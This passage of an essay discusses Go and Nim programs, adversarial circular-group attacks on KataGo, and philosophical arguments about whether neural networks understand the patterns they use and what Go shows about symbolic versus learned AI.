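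The most recent KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. The larger convolutional networks that followed, and the transformers of summer 2026, are stronger in ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' results show that this is weak evidence that they handle rings well. The 2026 transformers have advantages over the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, including far more training data and examples of rings. How often a newly trained attacker would beat the current version is unknown.

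### Nim, where no shortcut works

A rough liberty count is good enough in almost every game of Go, but rough counting is useless in Nim, a much simpler game. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A complete winning rule for Nim has been known for more than a century. It uses the pile sizes written in binary and lined up in columns. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move should take two counters from the pile of 3. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with every column even.

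Parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, is hard to learn from examples because partial information helps so little. If one pile in Nim is covered, the visible piles don't show whether a column is odd or even. With one corner of a Go board covered, it is usually still possible to get a good idea of who is ahead. A Go network can therefore make steadily better predictions during training as it takes account of more stones. In Nim, taking account of all the piles but one brings almost no improvement, so the training rule has little to guide its adjustments.

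Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. In *Impartial Games* (2022), they report that adjusting the training settings did little to solve its problems. Impartial games are those in which both players always have the same moves available. Every position in a large class of these games is provably equivalent to a Nim pile, so the difficulty is not limited to Nim.

Zhou and Riis argue that self-play makes the problem worse than parity alone would. This may be because search corrects a network only if the value head evaluates later positions more accurately than earlier ones. If its evaluations of both are guesses, the network trains on search results that are no better than those guesses.

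The study appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. In Queen Mary University of London's March announcement, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis says that such a program can become competitive while missing the best move in many positions. The paper therefore proposes measures of mastery beyond the share of games won. That share can be misleading, since KataGo had beaten strong opponents for years before anyone discovered, in 2022, that it had trouble with rings.

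But the two failures have different causes. KataGo's shortcut works on nearly all groups, and extra examples of circular groups improved its judgement considerably. Nim has no comparable shortcut, and every game is full of positions that require the exact rule.

Riis has found that a different input makes the game easier. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, compares a network that receives only the current piles with one that also receives the previous position. The first stays close to chance, while the second can learn a local rule. For example, if a player has left piles of 1, 4 and 5, every binary column contains an even number of 1s. If the opponent then reduces the 5 to 2, 101 becomes 010, which changes all three columns. The player can change them back by reducing the 4 to 3, since 100 becomes 011, without adding up the columns over all the piles. But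 this works only if the columns were even before the opponent moved, so it lets a player keep a winning position without being able to recognise one from the piles alone.

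## Whether the networks understand the patterns they use

"Understanding a pattern" can mean at least four things, so in many arguments about Go programs, people could agree on every fact about how a program plays and still disagree about whether it understands the game. The same is true of a network that plays Nim. The rule that a group with two secure eyes is alive can illustrate these meanings.

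The least demanding sense of understanding is reliable use, which means correctly judging which groups will live, even in positions one has never seen. Tracking means having an internal state that changes with the number of eyes and affects the choice of move. Knowing why the two-eye rule holds is harder. A player who knows that it depends on the attacker filling one point at a time can work out that a group would need three eyes if players placed two stones per turn. Finally, understanding can mean being able to explain the rule to someone else or apply it in another setting.

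People can have some of these abilities without the others. A beginner who can recite the rule may still overlook a false eye during a game. A strong player may see at a glance that a group is dead but struggle to explain how they know.

### Reliable use

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that networks form general ideas from particular examples, an ability philosophers have long attributed to the mind. John Locke held that general ideas come from experience of particular things, but he never clearly explained how the mind forms them. The general idea of a triangle, for example, has to cover both equilateral and scalene triangles, and nobody has ever seen a triangle that is both.

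Buckner argues that both the brain and a deep convolutional network transform their input step by step until irrelevant differences no longer interfere with the task. In photographs, these differences include size, position and viewing angle. A cat seen from the front may look more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. The network's filters detect a feature in one form. Pooling layers then pass on only the strongest response from several neighbouring points, which discards the feature's exact location. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the categories start out like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and each layer unfolds them a little until a flat surface can separate them. On this account, one encoding is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that a task requires the network to ignore.

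Go is one of Buckner's main examples. Experts describe positions with words like "influence" and "stability", and these properties mostly stay the same when the board is rotated or the stones are shifted slightly. AlphaGo's policy network usually beat Pachi without any search, so Buckner credits its strength to what it had abstracted from earlier games. In a University of Houston article, Buckner says such systems acquire "subtle, abstract, intuitive knowledge".

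Buckner cautions that abstraction is only one component of intelligence, and that the argument doesn't cover concepts in the stricter sense that requires shared standards of correct use. Buckner's later book is bolder. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), the book argues that suitably configured networks can explain a wide range of human and animal cognitive abilities.

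The evidence from Go supports Buckner's conclusion better than it supports his proposed mechanism. AlphaGo's value network predicted new games almost as well as old ones once memorising no longer helped it, so it must have treated many different boards alike. But AlphaGo's policy network had no pooling layers, and pooling suits Go poorly because a stone one point away from B1 may not save the corner group. Leela Zero's four separate ladder indicators show that convolution does not make a network treat rotated patterns alike either.

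Buckner also suggests that this process may not be able to capture certain properties, such as the number of things in a set. That number stays the same in whatever order someone counts them, and recognising this requires ignoring every possible reordering, not just the common ones. Buckner leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn this without additional components. A group's liberty count is the same kind of property, since it doesn't depend on the route taken around the group. If David Wu's explanation of the circular-group failure is right, KataGo's count does depend on the route, which is the kind of error Buckner's account would lead us to expect.

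Networks that classify photographs have a comparable weakness. Carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice, can make them confidently mislabel a picture. Buckner suggests that such pictures may not matter if the aim is to explain perception under natural conditions. This defence is weaker for Go, where a circular group is an ordinary legal position that a human opponent can build. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human robust" if no opponent can lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, a standard KataGo has repeatedly failed to meet.

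Whether KataGo reliably uses the pattern "this group is safe" depends on which cases count. Large rings rarely matter in the games people play, so in those games it clearly does. Ladders are harder to set aside because they are common, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them.

### Tracking, and what the internal states mean

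Using patterns reliably isn't enough for understanding, because a large enough lookup table could do the same. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a vast prewritten list. It would converse as well as a person, but few people would call it intelligent. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works inside as well as on what it does.

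*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) argues that this objection works against the chess program Deep Blue, which relied on brute calculation and knowledge supplied by grandmasters, but is much less plausible against a program that teaches itself. This contrast is too simple. Deep Blue evaluated new positions rather than retrieving stored answers, and a network can learn to be a partial Blockhead, as AlphaGo's value network did when it trained on human games and began to memorise who had won them. Lyre argues more convincingly that someone has to examine at least part of a system's inner workings before crediting it with intelligence.

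In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe three kinds of understanding to look for inside a model, starting from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. A model has conceptual understanding if it brings different appearances of one thing under a single internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and keeps them up to date. It has principled understanding if it has replaced a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

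Their standard for a feature requires more than a successful probe. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature was therefore sensitive to the bridge, specific to it, and a cause of what the model wrote.

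Leela Zero's channel 118 partly meets this standard, because Haoxing Du's patching experiment showed that the channel affects the choice of move. But it responds to obstacles on a diagonal whether or not there is a ladder, and it covers only one direction. No one has found a feature in the network that covers all four directions, as a single concept of a ladder would.

The best example of a network keeping track of a whole board comes from Othello, where a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to make legal moves. It still did so in games that began with an opening move they had withheld from training, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found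 that simple probes could read the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly, provided the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black and white. (KataGo's programmers chose the same kind of labels for its input.) When researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the Othello model has state-of-the-world understanding, but they also report that it seemed to use its internal board less near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts that take less computation work there. Go networks receive the board as input, so they don't have to infer where the stones are, but they do have to work out the status of groups. KataGo's ownership map estimates this at every point, usually correctly.

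In his Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, John Searle denied that any such state is enough. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. With a good enough book, his answers would satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but he would still have no idea what they meant. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

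Searle's main target was symbolic AI, and a network contains no book of rules about Go, but a person who had never heard of the game could still do the network's arithmetic by hand, without knowing that some of the numbers stood for stones. A single 3×3 layer with 256 channels requires about 213 million multiplications for one position, which would take nearly seven years at one per second. Searle gave defenders of networks a similar answer in 1990. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who carry out the calculation together. No one in the gym would understand Chinese, and Searle held that the gym as a whole wouldn't either.

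Lyre reviews the two best-known replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. One is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the room and the rule book. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word of Chinese. The other is that a robot with cameras and arms could connect the symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that the camera would only supply more symbols. Neither of Searle's answers has ended the debate.

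If the argument works at all, it applies to networks. But it also applies to a program that proves groups alive with Benson's theorem, and it would apply to a future KataGo that never misjudged a ring. No discovery about a program's play or its internal numbers could support or weaken the argument, so it doesn't help to distinguish networks that have captured a pattern from those that have not.

Go also differs from Chinese in a way that makes the argument less intuitively convincing. The word for "tree" refers to trees, and nobody could learn that from grammar alone. Lyre points out that a chess knight refers to nothing outside the game. It is a knight because of the part it plays under the rules, and the same is true of a Go stone. Lyre calls this kind of meaning a functional role and thinks a program could acquire everything essential to meaning within the game by learning such roles.

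Lyre then raises a different doubt, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a god creating a copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. In it, someone is doing exactly what a mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein suggested that this person isn't calculating, because calculation belongs to a practice in which people learn rules, apply them and correct each other. By this standard, Lyre concludes, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it takes no part in the shared practice of the game.

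The social objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. KataGo plays strangers on public servers, and Shin Jin-seo memorised an opening from it. When people discovered its errors with circular groups, Wu changed its training to correct them. KataGo doesn't join in these exchanges as a person would, but it is now part of the practice that Lyre found missing. None of this altered what its network computes, which suggests that whether it plays Go and whether it understands a given pattern are separate questions.

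A more useful test is whether a network's internal state plays the same functional role as a group. The rules treat any connected stones as one unit for capture, so a state that matched this role exactly would treat a ring like any other group. KataGo's internal state doesn't, so whatever its network tracks only approximates what players mean by a group. The ordinary code that updates KataGo's board applies the capture rule exactly, even to rings, but it can't predict whether a group will survive.

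### Knowing why a pattern holds

A person who knows why a method works can tell where it will stop working. The method of passing liberty counts in Wu's account gives the right count only if each liberty can reach a given stone by a single route. Anyone who has noticed this can predict that the method will fail on a ring of stones, even if they have never seen one.

Compression is evidence that a network has learned a regularity, but it leaves open whether the network has learned the reason for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) links comprehension to compression, on the grounds that a good explanation shortens a set of observations by using regularities in them. Dennett's definition of a pattern also rests on compression. The paper describes an "explanatory view" of networks, on which their internal structures are implicit explanations, because a network that learns to generalise also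 compresses information about the world. That view would make this kind of understanding easy for networks to acquire, but KataGo's method of judging groups is highly compressed and still wrong about rings.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This improvement happened only when training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over memorising each answer.

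The researchers worked out the method from the weights. The network represents each number as a rotation and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For numbers $a$ and $b$, each possible answer $c$ gets a score that is essentially

$$s(c)=\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where each $k$ is a different speed of rotation. The right answer scores 1 at every speed. A single speed doesn't separate it clearly from all the others, as this example for 55 + 71 shows:

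| Possible answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

At the slow speed, 12 is almost as good as 13, and at the fast speed, 30 is almost as good as 13. When the two speeds are combined, 13 is clearly the best. The trained network used five speeds.

This method works on both the training examples and sums the network has never seen because going once round the circle always brings a number back to where it started. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit therefore meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, including that it unifies many facts and relies on something true. It's a strong case, although the network can't use the idea for any other purpose. It trained only on a clock with 113 hours, and nothing in the method would adjust to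 one with 97.

No one has found anything comparable in a Go network. The 40-block Leela Zero probably uses a real shortcut for ladders, but it is less accurate on ladders of unusual length, even though the same reasoning applies to them. KataGo's training on circular groups is stronger evidence, because each defence failed on new variations of the ring that someone who knows why rings are vulnerable would recognise as the same case.

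The networks do better with patterns that have no exact reason behind them. Nobody can state precisely why one opening move is worth slightly more than another, and a well-calibrated estimate may be all the understanding anyone has of the difference.

### Insight and transfer

*Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) compares AlphaGo with animals instead of people. Psychologists who study insight in animals look for two abilities. One is trying out a solution mentally before acting. The other is a general grasp of how things work, such as knowing that a rigid object can bear weight. This grasp lets an animal use familiar objects in new ways.

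These studies also show how easily a clever performance can mislead. In 2002 a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She had hardly any experience with wire, and the researchers suspected that she understood hooks. But Betty sometimes made a hook and then pushed the wrong end into the tube, and biologists later found that wild crows of her species normally make hooked tools. Psychologists therefore give animals problems unlike any they have met, and vary the details to find out what they understand. Moving the stone that blocks a ladder, or changing one stone to break a ring, tests a Go network in the same way.

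Halina finds that AlphaGo has the first ability, because its tree search tests moves in simulated games and can find moves that its training didn't favour. The comparison is fair, but programmers wrote the search procedure, so the search is evidence about the whole program rather than the learned patterns. Jenner and colleagues' chess experiments are better evidence about a network itself, since they found that a chess network represents future moves in a single pass.

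According to Halina, AlphaGo lacks the second ability because everything it learned is tied to one version of Go. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points receives extra points. In the Korean variant bangneki, the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the losing margin. A human player can adjust to either rule after hearing it once, but AlphaGo has no way to take it into account. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one method, but it trained separately for each game and transferred nothing between them.

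KataGo is more flexible than the program Halina discussed. Its input includes the scoring rules and White's compensation, and it adjusts its play to both, but only because its training games varied these settings. It has no input for a bonus on the corner points. If a programmer added that bonus to the scoring code, it would affect the search near the end of the game, when the search can reach finished positions, but the network's opening moves would stay the same.

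The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards this lack of transfer as decisive. For Mitchell, understanding is the ability to use what one has learned in unfamiliar kinds of situations, so a program that plays Go brilliantly but can do nothing else has a skill without understanding. Mitchell bases this view on the role of concepts, which she and David Krakauer call "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition" in a 2023 article quoted by Beckmann and Queloz. A person can apply the concept of surrounding something to a Go group, a castle or an argument, but nothing in KataGo connects Go groups to anything outside the game.

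This is hard to dispute as a description of the programs, but it may be too strict as a condition for understanding a pattern in Go. A Go professional who takes up chess starts as a beginner, and nobody infers that the professional never understood Go. Transfer to a slightly altered version of the same game is a fairer requirement. Leela Zero does poorly even by this standard, because it had to learn the same ladder four times on a single board.

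Beckmann and Queloz suggest a way to accommodate both sides. They borrow psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the ability to apply what one has already learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new on the spot. A trained network's weights stay fixed while it plays, so any understanding in them is crystallised. On this view, Mitchell's objection is correct about fluid understanding but does not apply to the crystallised kind.

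### Whether understanding requires explanation

After AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from the European research project REINS, argued that the program had not matched what people achieved over thousands of years. Human knowledge of Go is largely explicit, so players can discuss it, write it down and teach it. The program's knowledge is entirely implicit, and the post held that nobody could extract it except by playing against the program.

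Later research has disproved the last point. Du found part of Leela Zero's ladder judgement by replacing numbers inside the network, and Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internal numbers to select puzzles that grandmasters appear to have learned from. But in both cases, people extracted the information without any explanation from the programs.

The contrast with human players is also less sharp than the blog post *go figure* suggests. The post quotes, at second hand, the professional Michael Redmond, who described being sure of the right move without being able to say exactly how: "I just see it." Buckner reports that experts often can't state their strategies as explicit rules, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued long before AlphaGo that this is normal for experts of all kinds. If understanding a pattern required being able to explain it, the strongest players would not understand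 many of the patterns they use best.

Fluent explanation doesn't guarantee understanding either. Earlier work had found that language models that recommend Go moves and comment on them can choose a suitable move but explain it inaccurately. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a version of one such model, LoGos, could recognise atari, a threat to capture stones on the next move. Although the model could use the word in a sentence, its answers didn't reliably change when the researchers changed the relevant stones, and it was less accurate for larger groups.

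Explanation is therefore better treated as evidence of understanding than as a condition for it. Redmond may be unable to justify a particular move, but he could certainly explain why a group with one eye is dead, demonstrate it on the board, and recognise a mistake when an opponent pointed it out. KataGo can show a sequence of moves that kills the group. This partial explanation is often the one a human player wants, but it does not give a general reason that would also apply to other groups.

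### The argument from circular groups

KataGo misjudges circular groups, so perhaps it never understood groups at all. The capture rule is simple and makes no exception for them, so anyone who understands the rule should judge these groups correctly without special practice. An approximation of the rule would work on shapes covered in training and fail on others, which is how KataGo behaves. Tseng and colleagues similarly conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

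Human experts have blind spots too, including one that psychologists call functional fixedness. In a classic experiment, people receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and must attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container. Halina suggests that proverbs and standard sequences have a similar effect on Go players. Generations learned that "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo sometimes crawled along the second line for many moves to its advantage. It also abandoned standard corner sequences before professionals considered them finished. Before AlphaGo, many professionals believed human play was approaching perfection. They were wrong about important patterns, but nobody concluded that they had never understood territory or influence.

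The two kinds of error differ in what it takes to correct them. Professionals could adopt AlphaGo's ideas after seeing them in its games. A beginner who loses a ring can defend rings of every size once told that a ring's liberties count like those of any other group. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily tell novices how to defend against the attack. KataGo still could not defend rings of every size after more than a year of training on such positions.

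This reply is convincing, with two qualifications. Tseng and colleagues don't report an experiment with beginners, so the claim that beginners correct the error at once is based on the judgement of experienced players. The claim is very plausible, but nobody has measured how often a beginner would still overlook a ring 150 moves into a difficult game. The comparison is also uneven, because a beginner can be told about the error in a sentence, while KataGo has no input for such an explanation and has to learn from examples alone.

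The comparison is uneven but still informative. One sentence is enough to correct the beginner, who already has a rule that applies to any connected stones and only has to notice that it covers rings too. KataGo's network seems to have no such rule. The failure therefore shows that the network doesn't know why groups live and die. It doesn't show that the network tracks nothing, and the network has still judged millions of ordinary groups correctly.

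The error may even presuppose some tracking of survival, since a state that had nothing to do with survival could not be wrong about it. Some philosophers hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and that it can acquire this function through selection. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training is a form of selection and so gives a network's internal states such functions. If training kept certain numbers in KataGo because they helped predict which groups would survive, then a high value for a doomed ring misrepresents its chance of survival. A sceptic can answer that training selected the numbers only for predicting survival in the games it contained, which hardly ever included large rings, so the function may never have extended to those rings.

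Both sides of this argument speak as if the network had a single way of judging groups, but Beckmann and Queloz think language models usually work in several ways at once. They describe these models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some shallow, that run side by side without much central control. For example, researchers found a circuit in one language model that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly. The model still rejects some valid arguments with absurd premises, because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit. Similarly, the chess network's intermediate layers favoured the right move before later layers replaced it.

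KataGo may fail on rings because it has no mechanism that counts a ring's liberties correctly, or because it has one but a cruder estimate overrides it. These explanations would lead to different conclusions about whether it understands groups, and researchers can't tell which is true from its moves alone. They could start by probing each layer for the ring's true liberty count. If the probe succeeded in some layer, they could strengthen that signal and check whether KataGo then defended the ring.

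## What the Go programs show about the limits of symbolic models

Go programs built on hand-written rules never came close to professional play, while programs that learned their own patterns became stronger than any human player. People have drawn three conclusions from this. The most sweeping is that symbols cannot express the patterns of good play. A more cautious one is that people cannot write the patterns down, even if some set of symbols could express them. The third is that artificial intelligence no longer needs symbolic systems. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and Go provides the most evidence about the second.

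### A network is also a program

If any finite program counts as a symbolic description, symbols can express the patterns, because a trained network is a finite program made up of a list of numbers and a few arithmetical operations on them. The residual blocks of the larger AlphaGo Zero network contain about 46 million weights, each with a limited number of digits. Someone could print the whole calculation as one enormous formula, and a computer that followed it would rate every move exactly as the network does. Claude's hand-designed network for 9 by 9 Go shows that explicit Go logic can also be translated into weights.

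The symbols in the printed formula would stand for quantities like "the value of channel 118 at D4". The formula would therefore not be a symbolic representation in the narrower sense, which uses named items such as groups and eyes. It is harder to say whether the network's patterns also have an exact description in terms that a player would recognise.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a reason to doubt this in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He thought that people follow explicit rules when they reason consciously, but that most skilled behaviour comes from an "intuitive processor" that works like a network. There, the concept of coffee is a pattern of activity over many units. Each unit stands for something finer than a word, such as brown liquid touching porcelain, and the pattern changes with the context. Exact laws hold only for the units, while rules about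 coffee or living groups describe the processor approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

The findings from inside Go networks fit this picture. Leela Zero's channel 118 roughly matches a concept that players could name, a stone in the ladder's path, but the calculation behind it is spread over many channels. There may still be an exact description that nobody has found. The weights of the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 also looked unreadable until researchers found that it was combining rotations.

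### What experts cannot report

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands, for instance, without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer towards that side, in a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to ride. But Polanyi could write it down, so symbols can sometimes express knowledge that experts cannot report.

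The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts often can't state rules for what they do, and he developed the idea with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They thought that beginners follow rules, such as the standard values of chess pieces, while experts respond directly to the whole situation. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers read out about once a second while playing at five seconds per move. He still did better than his opponent, a slightly weaker master. This shows that good moves need little conscious calculation, although Kaplan could have been following rules unconsciously.

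The Dreyfus brothers also warned that experts pressed for rules will fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. If so, Go programmers who interviewed strong players were collecting the wrong information. Epstein reports that early studies suggested chess masters see the board as an assembly of small familiar shapes, but that psychologists later found no evidence that Go masters rely on such shapes. The Go masters seemed to give each stone several roles at once, in fights across the board, and to change those roles as play went on. Templates like GNU Go's can't easily capture these changing roles.

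In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus also argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a place in the human world. AlphaGo has neither, so its success counts against this broader claim, at least for Go, even though it supports his criticism of rules.

In chess, people could write down enough knowledge for a program to beat the world champion, as Deep Blue did in 1997. According to Epstein, Deep Blue judged positions by adding up about 8,000 weighted terms, which grandmasters helped to tune, and usually searched six to eight moves ahead. *Learning to Play* concludes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

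Even in chess, learned patterns worked better than hand-written features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. At that time, Stockfish still evaluated positions using hand-written features. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) notes that the current version, Stockfish 18, evaluates them with a neural network.

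The claim that people cannot write the patterns down therefore holds up well, but only as a matter of degree. Hand-written knowledge was enough to beat the best human at chess, though not to match a learned evaluation. In Go, it fell far short of both. Decades of failure also don't prove that no better approach would have worked. The limit may lie in what human programmers can manage, since Claude wrote a respectable 9 by 9 Go player directly into a network's weights.

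### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that researchers should stop trying to write such knowledge down. He describes the same cycle in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning, which can use much more computing power. He attributes this to the steadily falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing power will favour human knowledge, but after a few years much more power is available. In Go, Sutton writes, efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively at scale.

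The history of Go programs supports most of this account. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games or hand-coded features, played better than AlphaGo, which used both. Global pooling, which is useful for many tasks besides Go, saved KataGo about as much training as all its Go-specific features combined.

The "or worse" part of the claim is less convincing. KataGo's hand-coded features made training faster, and its ladder inputs helped with a problem that most of the Leela Zero networks in xela's test couldn't solve. There is no sign that these inputs held KataGo back. Human knowledge seems to do the most harm when it replaces learning, as it did in the older programs, and much less when a network can learn how much to rely on it.

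In his essay, Sutton wants researchers to build in methods for making discoveries and leave out the discoveries themselves. This argues against writing down how to play Go well, but leaves room for writing a search program. Tree search is a symbolic procedure, since it keeps a list of discrete positions and chooses among them by an explicit formula. The essay is therefore not an argument against symbolic AI in general, although it is sometimes taken as one.

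### Rules that apply to any case

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had defended symbols on different grounds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system explains this easily because both thoughts combine the same parts by the same rule. A network might learn one thought without the other. Designers could build a network that guaranteed both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that such a network would only be running a symbolic system, as transistors can.

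Systematicity takes several forms in Go. A player who can judge a black group can also judge the same group in white, elsewhere on the board, or rotated. KataGo's designers ensured that it treats both colours alike by labelling stones "own" and "opponent". Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so a network can largely recognise a shape wherever it appears, except near the edges. Leela Zero, like AlphaGo Zero, trained on rotated and reflected positions, but nothing in its architecture makes it treat them alike, and it developed a separate ladder indicator for each direction.

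Leela Zero still evaluates the four directions about equally well, so a network can behave systematically without having one rule for every case. But this requires training examples of each case, and KataGo had hardly any examples of large rings. The written capture rule covers large rings without examples because it begins "for any group $x$", and $x$ can be a single stone or a ring. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) lists operations over variables like this $x$ among the abilities he thinks AI may need from the start.

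KataGo's failure with rings is the kind of gap one would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The modular addition network is harder for them to explain, because it learned a procedure that works for every pair of numbers on its clock without a designer building it in. They could answer that training produced an implementation of a symbolic rule. That may be right, but they would be conceding that a system can learn such a rule from examples. The disagreement would then be about how often this happens and how to tell when it has.

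### What DeepMind built in

Marcus wrote his paper in response to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero had started "*tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. He treats the ability of a human or artificial system as the product of its built-in algorithms, ways of representing information and knowledge, together with its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. He points out that AlphaGo Zero came with the rules and the layout of the board, a tree search, special handling of the board's symmetry, and convolution. The team that chose these features included the European champion Fan Hui. Later programs make it possible to check how much each feature contributed.

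AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the board after a move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise when a game is over. MuZero uses a learned model for all three inside its search, and still plays Go slightly better than AlphaZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero, trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, matched a search that used the real rules even when both had ten seconds per move.

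Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied planning without exact rules. They trained small MuZero networks for 9 by 9 Go and for Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. They also added a decoder that turns the model's internal numbers back into a picture of the board. The pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurred by the twentieth. In Gomoku, the search placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won.

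These mistakes did surprisingly little harm. MuZero's estimate of the winner stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. In Go, its value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them during the search cancelled many of the errors. More search continued to improve play in both board games, but in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, very large searches made it worse. MuZero also still depends on the rules during training, when an exact program has to run each game and determine the winner.

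AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and its search evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation. AlphaZero used neither technique, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This result shows that superhuman play doesn't require these techniques, but it doesn't measure how much they help, because the two programs differed in other ways too.

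Silver and colleagues explain that convolution suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and liberties depend on neighbouring points. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution, "or something doing similar work", did as well with comparable training. Early evidence supported him. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation during play. Ju and colleagues did better by combining the two, which raised their program's win rate on the full board from 53.6% to 60.9%.

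KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 seems to go against Marcus's expectation. His qualification partly allows for this, because a transformer also applies the same weights at every point. But its attention step has no built-in preference for neighbouring points, so training can supply much of what Marcus thought designers had to provide.

All of these programs kept tree search, and even AlphaGo Zero's raw network learned from earlier searches. Marcus notes that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had no tree search, no game rules and no special handling of symmetry. He suspects that DeepMind tried that program on Go without success and never reported it, but he has no direct evidence, so this adds little to his case. The strength that all the later programs gain from search supports his case much better.

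So Marcus was right that AlphaGo Zero was no blank slate. But later programs replaced most of the items on his list, usually with more learning, as Sutton would expect. No single program replaced them all. MuZero kept convolution and tree search, and KataGo's transformers still use the exact rules and tree search.

### In what sense AlphaGo is a hybrid

Marcus calls these programs hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic techniques. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such hybrids into classes, which *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises. He put AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the class he calls Symbolic[Neuro], where a symbolic problem solver uses a neural network as a subroutine for recognising patterns.

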